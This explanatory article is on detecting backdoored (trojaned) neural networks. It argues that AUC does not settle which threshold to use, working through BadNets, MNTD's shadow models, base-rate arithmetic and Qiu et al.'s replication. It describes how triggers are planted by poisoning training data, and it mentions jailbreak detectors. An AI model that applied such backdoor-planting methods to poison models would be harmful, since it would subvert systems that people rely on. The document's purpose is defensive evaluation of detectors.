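# Threshold selection in backdoor detection: why AUC does not settle whether a given model is trojaned

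## Backdoored models, detectors that score them, and what AUC measures

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but gives the output the attacker wants when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Such a network is called "backdoored" or, in many papers, "trojaned".

Researchers have built many detectors that examine a trained network for signs of a backdoor. Most of them give the network a score for how suspect it is. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank backdoored networks above clean ones. Because AUC is calculated without choosing a cut-off score, anyone using a detector to decide whether to trust or reject a single network must choose the cut-off separately.

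### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To plant a backdoor, the researchers copied some training images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the ordinary and altered images together. It learned both to classify ordinary signs and to label stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs.

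The yellow square is the trigger here. Given stop signs that carried it, the network classified 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. That figure is the attack success rate: of the inputs that contain the trigger, the share to which the network gives the attacker's chosen label. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

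A test on ordinary photographs would not have exposed the backdoor. An honestly trained version of the network averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, and the backdoored one 89.3%. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, the backdoored network averaged 90.2% on clean images but misclassified 93.7% of the stop signs that bore the flower. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of the test images contains the trigger, and the attacker has trained the network to do well on images without it. The owner of the test set can't add the trigger, because only the attacker knows what it looks like.

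The averages hide some damage. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the honestly trained network to 82.9% in the one backdoored with the yellow square, and to 76.3% in the one backdoored with a third trigger, a picture of a bomb. Someone who had the honestly trained network might have found the drop suspicious. A buyer doesn't have it to compare against, and honestly trained networks have weak classes too. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that when a network keeps getting one category wrong, it is hard to tell a backdoor from bad training.

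On simpler tasks, even this small trace nearly disappears. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 256 clean classifiers of handwritten digits and 256 backdoored ones whose trigger was a square of at most five by five pixels. They report 98.47% accuracy for the clean networks and 98.35% for the backdoored ones, with an attack success rate of 99.76%. The accuracy gap, about a tenth of a percentage point, is too small to tell the two groups apart.

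### The person who must accept or reject one network

Gu and colleagues described two ways a user could end up with a backdoored network. In the first, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends the design and training data to an outside firm, and accepts the trained weights if their accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. An attacker at the firm needs only to meet that level to get a backdoored network accepted. In the second, the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it to a new task.

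In the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, Reese and colleagues start from a similar premise. Organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, and often see little or nothing of the data and process behind them. The programme was concerned, for example, that an attacker could download a popular model from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, retrain it slightly to add a backdoor, and upload it again under a similar name.

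The operator of such a platform also has to decide whether a model is backdoored. Xu and colleagues name a model marketplace that vets what it sells as one natural user of a detector. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) give the scanning of model-sharing libraries as another use. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer, orders a model from a commercial training service, and must judge whether the service inserted a backdoor. A marketplace may scan thousands of networks and the authority only one, but each verdict concerns one network, here called the inspected model (many papers call it the target model). If the verdict is wrong, either an honest developer loses a sale or a backdoored network goes into use.

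Model-level detection decides whether a whole network is backdoored, unlike two related tasks that examine individual examples or inputs. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data. Activation clustering, for instance, groups examples by the activity they produce inside the network, because poisoned and ordinary examples tend to produce different patterns. Input-level detection checks each incoming input for a trigger. STRIP, for example, overlays the input with other images and measures how much the prediction changes. A trigger tends to override whatever else is in the image, so a prediction that stays fixed is suspicious.

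Xu and colleagues argue that model-level detection is the most widely applicable of these. Dataset-level methods need the training data, which the buyer seldom has, and they cannot catch an attacker who edits the weights directly. Input-level methods must run on every input while the network is in service, whereas a model-level check runs once. However, the inspector must judge the model without ever having seen an input that contains the trigger.

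### From a network to a score to a verdict

Nearly all model-level detectors follow the same steps, though their methods vary widely. They first extract features, reducing a network of perhaps millions of weights to a manageable set of measurements. Some detectors compute statistics of the weights themselves. Others feed the network a fixed set of inputs and record its outputs, or search for a small pattern that would act as a trigger and measure what they find. The detector then combines the features of a network f into a single score, s(f). Finally, someone compares the score with a threshold t, flagging f as backdoored if s(f) > t and calling it clean otherwise.

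*No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes one of the winning entries in the Rayan AI Contest, a detector that records the highest confidence a network reaches for each class. It assumes that these values are similar across classes in a clean network, whereas in a backdoored one the attacker's class has an unusually high value. The detector sets the largest value aside, fits an exponential distribution to the rest, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a value at least that large if it came from the same distribution as the others. It classifies the network as backdoored if the p-value is below 0.08. Since lower p-values are more suspicious, the score in the usual sense is the p-value with its sign reversed. The method adapts to each network's general level of confidence, but 0.08 is still a fixed threshold on the p-value, even though the paper presents the method as an alternative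 to a fixed threshold.

That detector examines only the model being inspected. Many others also need shadow models for comparison. A shadow model is a network that the defender trains, either clean or with a deliberate backdoor, to build or test a detector.

The need is clearest when the score comes from a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes information about a network as input and learns from labelled examples to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Defenders rarely have a ready supply of labelled networks for the task at hand, so they train their own, called shadow models. The clean shadow models differ in their random starting weights. To make the backdoored ones, the defender poisons the training data with triggers of the defender's own design. Because the real attacker's trigger is unknown, Xu and colleagues randomly chose each trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency,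 as well as the label it should produce, hoping the meta-classifier would learn something common to backdoors in general.

For their detector, MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models per task. For handwritten digits, this took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and scoring a new classifier afterwards took less than three milliseconds. They also tried to halve the work by training the meta-classifier only on clean networks and treating anything unusual as suspect. This did well on some tasks but worse than guessing on others.

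Shadow models can be used without a meta-classifier. Berta and colleagues train fewer than 30 networks, some clean and some backdoored, and score the inspected model by its median distance from the clean ones. Distance here measures how differently two networks behave on a chosen set of inputs. The backdoored networks then help show how large a distance should count as suspicious. Because these shadow models help set a threshold, they are also reference models, a broader term for any network known to be clean or backdoored that helps set a threshold, including one that somebody else trained.

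Berta and colleagues note that any threshold turns a score into a classifier. Changing the threshold changes the kind of mistake the classifier makes.

### Two error rates and a curve

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on models that locate objects in images, uses both terms this way. Both rates count whole models, so a false positive is a clean model that the detector flags, regardless of how that model handles individual images.

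Suppose a detector has scored six networks of known status. The three clean networks score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and the three backdoored networks score 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The scores separate the two groups fairly well, but the clean network at 0.60 looks more suspect than the backdoored one at 0.40. Lowering the threshold step by step gives the following rates.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | True positive rate | Clean models flagged | False positive rate |
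|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1/3 | none | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.90, 0.70 | 2/3 | none | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.90, 0.70 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | all three | 1 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| 0.20 | all three | 1 | 0.60, 0.30 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | all three | 1 | all three | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. With six networks, it is a staircase. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up by a third each time the threshold passes a backdoored model and right by a third each time it passes a clean one. If a detector scored every backdoored model above every clean one, its curve would go straight up and then straight across. If it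 scored models at random, its curve would, over many networks, stay close to the diagonal.

AUC, which some papers write as AUROC, is the area under this curve. It also has a meaning that does not mention the curve at all:

AUC = P(score of a random backdoored model > score of a random clean model)

This result comes from medical testing. In 1982 Hanley and McNeil showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease looks more suspect than a randomly chosen person without it. They also connected the area to the Wilcoxon statistic, an older tool for comparing two groups by rank. You can therefore compute an AUC by pairing each person who has the disease with each person who doesn't and counting how often the one with the disease looks more suspect.

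Pairing each of the three backdoored models with each of the three clean ones gives nine pairs. The backdoored models at 0.90 and 0.70 each score higher than all three clean models, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.40 scores higher than the clean models at 0.10 and 0.30 but lower than the one at 0.60, which adds two more. Eight of the nine pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would have counted as half a pair.

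The area under the staircase is also 8/9. Each clean model contributes a vertical strip one third wide, whose height is the share of backdoored models that score above that model. The height is 2/3 for the clean model at 0.60 and 1 for the other two, so the area is 1/3 × (2/3 + 1 + 1) = 8/9. An AUC of 1 means that every backdoored model scores above every clean one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

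### Comparing detectors without a threshold

AUC lets two research groups compare their detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. One detector produces a p-value, another a distance between networks, and a third the output of a meta-classifier, so no single threshold would make sense for all of them. AUC avoids this problem by measuring what share of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, a detector orders correctly. Researchers also do not have to agree on how many false alarms are tolerable, which a busy marketplace and a military buyer could well disagree about. Because every pair contains one model of each kind, the expected AUC does not depend on how many of each the test collection contains.

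Mazeika and colleagues ran a public contest in backdoor detection and ranked the entries by AUC, which they describe as a "threshold-free" measure. Papers on new detectors also use AUC to compare methods. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors in adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compares it with two earlier detectors. The new detector reached an AUC of 0.973, against 0.687 for PixB and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known detectors for image classifiers. On those networks, the new detector ranked the backdoored model above the clean one in about 97% of pairs, while Neural Cleanse did so in about half, as would be expected by chance.

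## How a near-perfect AUC can go with useless verdicts

AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models, so it can stay the same while the verdicts at a fixed threshold change. Suppose we square the scores of the six networks above. The clean networks go from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the backdoored ones from 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81. The order stays the same, so eight of the nine pairs are still ranked correctly and the AUC is still 8/9. But a threshold of 0.5, which flagged two backdoored networks and one clean one before squaring, now flags only the backdoored network at 0.81.

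### Same order, same AUC

The same is true of any strictly increasing function, that is, any function that always turns a higher score into a higher score. The proof takes two lines in *proxymate* (2026), a paper on estimates that rest on stand-in measurements. Let S₁ be the score of a random backdoored model and S₀ the score of a random clean one, so that the AUC is P(S₁ > S₀). If h is strictly increasing, then h(S₁) > h(S₀) exactly when S₁ > S₀, and therefore

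P(h(S₁) > h(S₀)) = P(S₁ > S₀)

The AUC is guaranteed to stay the same only if the function is strictly increasing, because a function that merely never decreases can give different scores the same value, and these ties can change the AUC. Applying a threshold creates such ties, since it reduces all scores to two verdicts. The AUC of the verdicts would therefore depend on the threshold, but papers report the AUC of the scores.

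An AUC therefore does not determine a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on the original six scores gives the same verdicts as a threshold of 0.25 on the squared ones, and the AUC is 8/9 either way. MNTD's average AUC of over 97% in the main tests by Xu and colleagues is likewise compatible with any threshold. For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUC as a measure of "potential" predictive ability. A high AUC means that good verdicts are possible for someone who knows where to put the threshold.

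A ranking is sometimes enough. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the popularity of rank-based metrics partly to information retrieval, where a page has room for a fixed number of results and only their order matters. A marketplace with enough staff to examine twenty networks by hand can similarly use a ranking to choose the twenty with the highest scores, but the buyer of a single network has no others to rank it against.

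### The same threshold on two sets of models

Suppose a defender trains a large number of shadow models and runs a detector on them. The scores of the clean ones follow N(−2, 1), a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and those of the backdoored ones follow N(2, 1). The difference between a random backdoored score and a random clean score then has mean 4 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

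AUC = Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The obvious threshold is 0, halfway between the two means. It flags 97.7% of the backdoored shadow models and 2.3% of the clean ones, so on a balanced set 97.7% of the verdicts are right.

The defender now inspects models that other people trained, and their scores are all 8 points higher. Clean models score N(6, 1) and backdoored ones N(10, 1). Adding 8 to every score preserves their order, so the AUC is still 0.998. But a clean model now falls below the threshold of 0 only if it scores more than six standard deviations below the clean mean, which happens about once in a billion models. In effect the detector flags every model, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%. If the scores had fallen by 8 instead, it would have passed every model, also with 50% accuracy.

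A threshold of 8 would bring the accuracy back to 97.7%, and anyone who knew which inspected models were backdoored could find that threshold. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists calibrating thresholds on the test data as a common pitfall in security research, because it easily gives over-optimistic results. The defender has no labels for the inspected models, and may have only one model and one score.

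Suppose that score is 7. It is five standard deviations above the average backdoored shadow model, which suggests a backdoor, yet it is ordinary for a clean inspected model. A careful defender might notice that 7 is far outside the range of both groups of shadow models and doubt the comparison. If the scores rise by 2 instead of 8, the AUC is still 0.998, but clean inspected models score N(0, 1) and the threshold flags half of them. The defender would then have no such warning, because a clean model with a score of 1 looks like a typical backdoored shadow model.

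### When the classes move together, and when they do not

A score shift is a change in the distribution of scores between the models used to set a threshold and the models inspected. So far both classes have shifted by the same amount, which makes the threshold useless but leaves the AUC unchanged. This kind of shift is easy to correct with a supply of clean models like those under inspection, because their scores would cluster around 6 instead of −2. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a routine version of this correction for security software. Retraining a detector tends to change its scores and break the old thresholds, so the method refits the scale on benign samples after every update.

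The two classes' scores can also shift by different amounts. Suppose the clean scores rise by 8 and the backdoored scores by only 5, to N(7, 1). The AUC drops to about 0.76, and only 69% of verdicts are correct even at the best threshold, 6.5. Neither moving the threshold nor applying any other increasing function to the scores can restore the lost separation. As *proxymate* concludes, fixing a poor ranking requires a different score.

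The table shows what the original threshold of 0 does under several shifts. All the standard deviations are 1.

| Shift | Mean clean score | Mean backdoored score | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both up by 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | about 100% | 50% |
| Both up by 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.998 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Clean up by 8, backdoored up by 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.76 | about 100% | about 100% |
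| Backdoored down by 3 | −2 | −1 | 0.76 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Clean up by 3, backdoored up by 5 | 1 | 7 | above 0.9999 | about 100% | 84% |

If only the backdoored scores fall, perhaps because an attacker uses a subtler trigger, the false positive rate stays at 2.3% but the detector misses most backdoored models. A defender who checks the threshold only on clean models would not notice the problem. In the last row, the scores of the two classes are further apart, so the AUC is higher, but the detector now flags 84% of clean models.

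A batch of inspected models may also mix several kinds. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that AUC compares positives and negatives across groups as well as within them. Suppose that half the inspected models score like the shadow models and the other half score 8 points higher. Within each half, the AUC is 0.998. But a backdoored model from the first half scores around 2, nearly always below a clean model from the second half, which scores around 6. The AUC of the whole batch is therefore only 0.75, and no single threshold gets more than about 74% of the verdicts right. The AUC reveals this problem only if the researcher pools the two kinds of model, because testing each kind separately gives 0.998 both times.

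Outside this constructed example, thresholds also seem to fail before rankings do. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a score that uses a language model's internal activity to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They ran one test of how well the score ranked prompts, another of its calibration, and a third of whether a threshold still worked on new data, since a score that does badly on one of these may do well on the other two. When the prompts changed, calibration and thresholds deteriorated before the ranking did.

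Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, measured how far accuracy can fall when a threshold is transferred from other datasets. The task was to judge whether a generated text is faithful to its source, using eleven automatic scores on nine datasets. For each dataset, Opitz fitted the threshold on the other eight. On one set of summaries, a score called FactCC had an AUC of 0.759, but its accuracy with the transferred threshold was 18.4%, far worse than a coin toss. BLEURT, which works quite differently, also got 18.4%, as would happen if both thresholds put nearly every summary in the same class and that class was wrong for most of them. Opitz concludes that AUC mostly predicts accuracy in the optimistic case, in which the threshold comes from the same kind of data as the test.

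### When few models are backdoored

Even the right threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the defender has somehow found the threshold of 8 and has a true positive rate of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 2.3%. The share of flagged models that are really backdoored also depends on the base rate π, the share of backdoored models among all those inspected:

share = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

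where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, then 100,000 models include 100 backdoored ones, of which the detector flags about 98. It also flags about 2,300 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged models are backdoored. The share would be 30% if one model in 100 were backdoored, 83% if one in ten were, and 97.7% on the balanced sets that researchers like to test on. The AUC is 0.998 in every case.

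*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* calls neglecting this arithmetic the base rate fallacy. In its example, a detector catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. If there are a hundred benign cases for every attack, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. In a survey of researchers whose security papers had been reviewed for the study, 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy is frequent in the field.

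If the defender raises the threshold from 8 to 9, the detector catches only 84% of the backdoored models, but it flags just 0.13% of the clean ones, and 38% of the models it flags are now backdoored. Whether 9 is the better threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss a backdoor compared with rejecting a clean model. The defender has to get both the base rate and the relative harm of each error from outside the detector.

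For a single model, the score itself tells the defender more than which side of the threshold it falls on. Clean and backdoored models are equally likely to score exactly 8, so that score leaves the chance of a backdoor at one in 1,000. Higher scores are stronger evidence of a backdoor, and at about 9.7 the model is as likely to be backdoored as clean. Calculating these probabilities requires calibration, meaning that the defender knows how scores relate to probabilities for models of this kind. Cross-entropy, which compares predicted probabilities with the true labels, gets worse when calibration fails, but AUC does not.

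### What 256 clean models can support

With rare backdoors, a useful detector needs a very low false positive rate, and it takes many clean models to establish one. Suppose a defender tests a threshold on n clean models and gets no false alarms. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is

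p ≈ 3/n

Xu and colleagues evaluated MNTD on 256 clean models for each task. If a threshold produced no false alarms on one task's 256 models, the defender could conclude only that the false positive rate is below about 1.2%. If the rate were 1.2% and one model in 1,000 were backdoored, there would be about twelve false alarms for every backdoored model, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false even if the detector missed nothing.

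To be confident that at least half the alarms are real, the defender would need to show a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which means testing 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Training them would take ten hours at the 12 seconds per shadow model that Xu and colleagues report for handwritten digits, and far longer for larger networks. The bound also covers only clean models like the ones tested. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), two clean models crossed the detector's threshold merely because their trainers had used a quarter of the learning rate.

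Estimating a false positive rate takes even more models than bounding it. Berlin gives a rule for the number of clean samples needed to estimate a rate p to within a fraction r of its value, again with 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Estimating a rate of 1% to within half its value (0.5% to 1.5%) takes 1,600 clean samples, and estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes 16,000. Berlin's tests used a collection of more than 280,000 card transactions, nearly all of them legitimate. In backdoor detection, each sample is a model, and a defender who wants another shadow model has to train it.

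### Measuring only the low false positive rates

Researchers in other parts of security have largely accepted that AUC gives too much weight to thresholds nobody would use. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) makes this case for attacks that try to tell whether a particular example was in a network's training data. The paper notes that false positive rates above 50% are useless to an attacker but account for more than half of the AUC. One simple attack guesses that an example was in the training data if the network's error on it is low. This attack is right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but it identifies no training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The paper compares it with an imaginary attack that identifies one training example in 1,000 with certainty and guesses at the rest. The imaginary attack is a serious breach of privacy, but its AUC is only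 about 0.51, lower than the simple attack's.

For calibrated scores, AUC amounts to an average of performance over many possible operating conditions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), summarising a 2009 argument by Hand, explains that the weights in this average depend on the scores themselves. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* adds that two models' AUCs can therefore be averages over different conditions, so comparing them is unreliable.

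The usual alternative is the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate. A researcher finds the threshold that only 1% of clean models exceed, for example, and measures the share of backdoored models above it. In the shadow set of the constructed example, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.33 and gives a true positive rate of 95%. A false positive rate of 0.1% puts it at 1.09 and gives 82%. A buyer can learn far more from these figures than from an AUC of 0.998 about how well the detector could perform when few false positives are allowed.

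They don't solve the threshold problem, though. On the inspected models, the researcher would find the same 95% and 82%, at thresholds of 8.33 and 9.09. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is a point on the ROC curve, and applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change that curve. Whoever calculates this rate uses the labels to pick a new threshold for each set of models. Berlin therefore treats the rate as a measure of detection quality and tests calibration separately, by checking whether a threshold set on one sample keeps its false positive rate on another.

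*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that researchers who report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less still leave out the base rate, meaning how rare positive cases are. Clean models are also scarce. With 256 of them, a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to two or three models, so the threshold depends on the few that happen to score highest. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to less than one model.

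Partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve from a false positive rate of zero up to a chosen limit, depends less on a single point. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on identifying training data, reports it alongside the true positive rate at low false positive rates because an area is more stable than one point on the curve. Dividing the area by the limit gives the average true positive rate over that range, which is about 90% for the constructed example with a limit of 1%. If the ROC curves of two detectors cross, the choice of limit can change which one scores higher. The average also doesn't show how many backdoored models the detector catches at the threshold in use. Because partial AUC is computed from the ROC curve, it too is the same for the shadow models and the inspected ones.

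### Two measured cases

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, ran into the problem with activation clustering, which looks for poisoned examples in training data. The method splits the examples of each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned if its size is below a threshold. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that the method would flag as close as possible to 5% of the examples in a clean validation set, then tested it on handwritten digits with a three-by-three-pixel trigger.

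When poisoned examples made up 26% of the attacked class, the method found 99% of them. When they made up 36%, it found none, although the AUC was 0.998. The poisoned cluster was still almost perfectly separate from the clean one, but it was too large to count as small. Guo and colleagues found no threshold that worked for every share of poisoned examples, and they note that the researchers who introduced the method had used different thresholds in different cases. Under the same rule, Guo and colleagues' own method found more than 90% of the poisoned digits at every share they tried, with about 5% false positives.

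The second case involves jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce output it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in the model's internal activity. For one detector, MTK, the researchers set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On real users' prompts, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only 200 prompts, chance could account for a rate of up to about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. MTK already used other prompts from the curated collection as examples of harmless text, and prompts from that collection got lower scores than real users' prompts, so the thresholds were too low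 for real traffic.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to roughly 5%, but almost all prompts from some attacks then went undetected. Against one family of jailbreaks aimed at Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the jailbreaks. A threshold with a false positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% would have caught all of them. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, as opposed to a ranking failure. For example, if every jailbreak scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 6%, the AUC is 0.94, and a threshold that allows 5% false positives catches none of the jailbreaks.

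## MNTD: a high AUC and no usable threshold

The two cases above concern training data and prompts, but MNTD, a meta-classifier by Xu and colleagues that judges whole models, clearly has the same problem. Its average AUC in their tests was above 97%, but they gave no threshold for turning its scores into verdicts. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) took a threshold from the shadow models, and about half of the resulting verdicts were wrong.

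### From ten inputs to one score

Xu and colleagues designed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) for a defender who has little clean data and can send inputs to the inspected model and read its outputs, but cannot see inside it. In their experiments, the attacker had half of each training set and the defender had only 2%, so the defender's shadow models were much less accurate than the inspected ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy and clean inspected models reached 61%. Xu and colleagues expected this gap, since a defender who could train a good model would not need someone else's.

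The defender trains the 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models described earlier. Xu and colleagues call the random choice of triggers jumbo learning, and one formula covers all the draws. If x is a clean input, the version with the trigger is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger lies and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. A small mask with α = 0 puts an opaque patch on the image, like the yellow square on the stop sign. A mask that covers the whole image, with α between 0.8 and 0.95, blends in a faint pattern. The defender also draws the share of training examples to poison, which ranges from 5% to 50%.

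Every shadow model then receives the same ten inputs, called queries. A ten-class network outputs ten numbers for each query, one per class, and these outputs are joined into a list of 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer neural network, turns this list into a single score, and training adjusts it so that backdoored shadow models score higher than clean ones. The queries start as random noise, and training also changes their pixels to help separate the two groups. Without this tuning, the AUC was up to 30% lower.

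To inspect a model, the defender sends it the ten tuned queries and gives the model's responses to the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues tested this on five tasks, with 256 clean models per task and 256 backdoored models per attack. A modification attack replaces part of the input with the trigger, while a blending attack spreads the trigger faintly over the whole input.

| Task | AUC, modification attack | AUC, blending attack |
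|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.77% | 99.99% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 91.95% | 95.45% |
| Spoken commands | 99.90% | 99.83% |
| Electricity records | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews | 89.23% | not applicable |

The nine figures average 97.1%. The ranking also remained accurate for triggers unlike those of the shadow models. With larger shapes, such as a heart or a diagonal line, the AUC was at least 96.7% on digits and 89.4% on photographs.

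### A prediction, but no threshold

For the last step, Xu and colleagues write that the meta-classifier's prediction determines whether the model is backdoored. But the prediction is a real number, and they don't say how high it must be for the model to count as backdoored. They didn't need a threshold for their results because they measured detection by AUC.

The meta-classifier's training suggests a threshold of zero. Its loss, binary cross-entropy, requires a probability, and an unbounded score s is usually converted into one with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which equals one half when s = 0. A positive score would then mean that a model is more likely backdoored than clean, at least among models like the shadow models. Researchers who later used MNTD did not adopt this rule. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) and *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*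 (2022) both note that the score has not passed through a sigmoid and is not the probability of a backdoor, and they set the threshold from the training models' scores.

The variant of MNTD that trains only on clean shadow models does have a threshold. There a high score means that a model looks clean, and the meta-classifier learns a cut-off ρ along with its weights. Once the scores sᵢ of the clean shadow models are fixed, the best ρ is the one that minimises

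(1/ν) × average of max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the defender chooses. Raising ρ a little increases the first term at a rate of 1/ν times the share of clean models below ρ, and it lowers the second term at a rate of 1. The two effects balance when a share ν of the clean shadow models scores below ρ. With ν = 0.05, for example, the cut-off would flag about 5% of them. Xu and colleagues nevertheless evaluated this variant by AUC too.

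### The median of the test models

Qiu and colleagues wanted a verdict on each model, so they looked for a rule in the code that Xu and colleagues had released. They report that the code uses the median score of the test models as the threshold. (Their paper is not consistent on this point, because its summary of MNTD names the median of the training models instead.)

Half of the test models were backdoored. If a detector ranks every backdoored model above every clean one, the median score falls between the two groups, and using it as the threshold classifies every model correctly. This is true wherever the scores lie. If they all rise by 8, as in the constructed example earlier, so does the median. Like AUC, accuracy at the test median therefore stays high even when the scores have moved far from those of the shadow models.

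The median also flags half of any collection, however many of the models are backdoored. Suppose that the ranking is perfect and that a share π of the models, less than half, is backdoored. The rule flags all of these and then enough clean models to make up half of the collection, so its false positive rate is

FPR = (1/2 − π) / (1 − π)

Even when the AUC is 1, the rule flags 44% of the clean models if one model in ten is backdoored, and almost exactly half of the clean ones if one in 1,000 is. If 80% of the models are backdoored, the rule flags no clean models but misses 37.5% of the backdoored ones.

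A model inspected alone would always pass this rule, because the median of one score is that score, and no score is higher than itself. The defender could add other models to the collection, but then the verdict would depend on which models were added. The same network could be flagged among clean models and pass among backdoored ones. Qiu and colleagues make the simpler objection that a defender can't know the scores of the test models in advance. The journal version of their paper, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), lists judging a single model among five factors that can make a detector fail.

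### The median of the shadow models

Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models used to train the meta-classifier. A defender has these scores, and since half of the shadow models are backdoored, the median should lie between the scores of the clean and backdoored models. The released code trains five meta-classifiers per task, each from different random starting weights. Qiu and colleagues tested each one on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models per attack.

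| Task | Meta-classifier | Shadow median (the threshold) | Test median, modification | Accuracy | Test median, blending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | −4.69 | 15.70 | 50.00% | 17.39 | 50.00% |
| MNIST | 2 | −0.80 | 6.93 | 50.20% | 7.70 | 50.19% |
| MNIST | 3 | −0.36 | 8.33 | 50.00% | 9.62 | 50.00% |
| MNIST | 4 | −3.46 | 5.60 | 50.00% | 7.03 | 50.00% |
| MNIST | 5 | −4.39 | 1.60 | 50.00% | 2.42 | 50.00% |
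| CIFAR-10 | 1 | −2.64 | 2.98 | 50.00% | 3.15 | 50.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | −0.24 | 3.14 | 50.00% | 3.21 | 50.19% |
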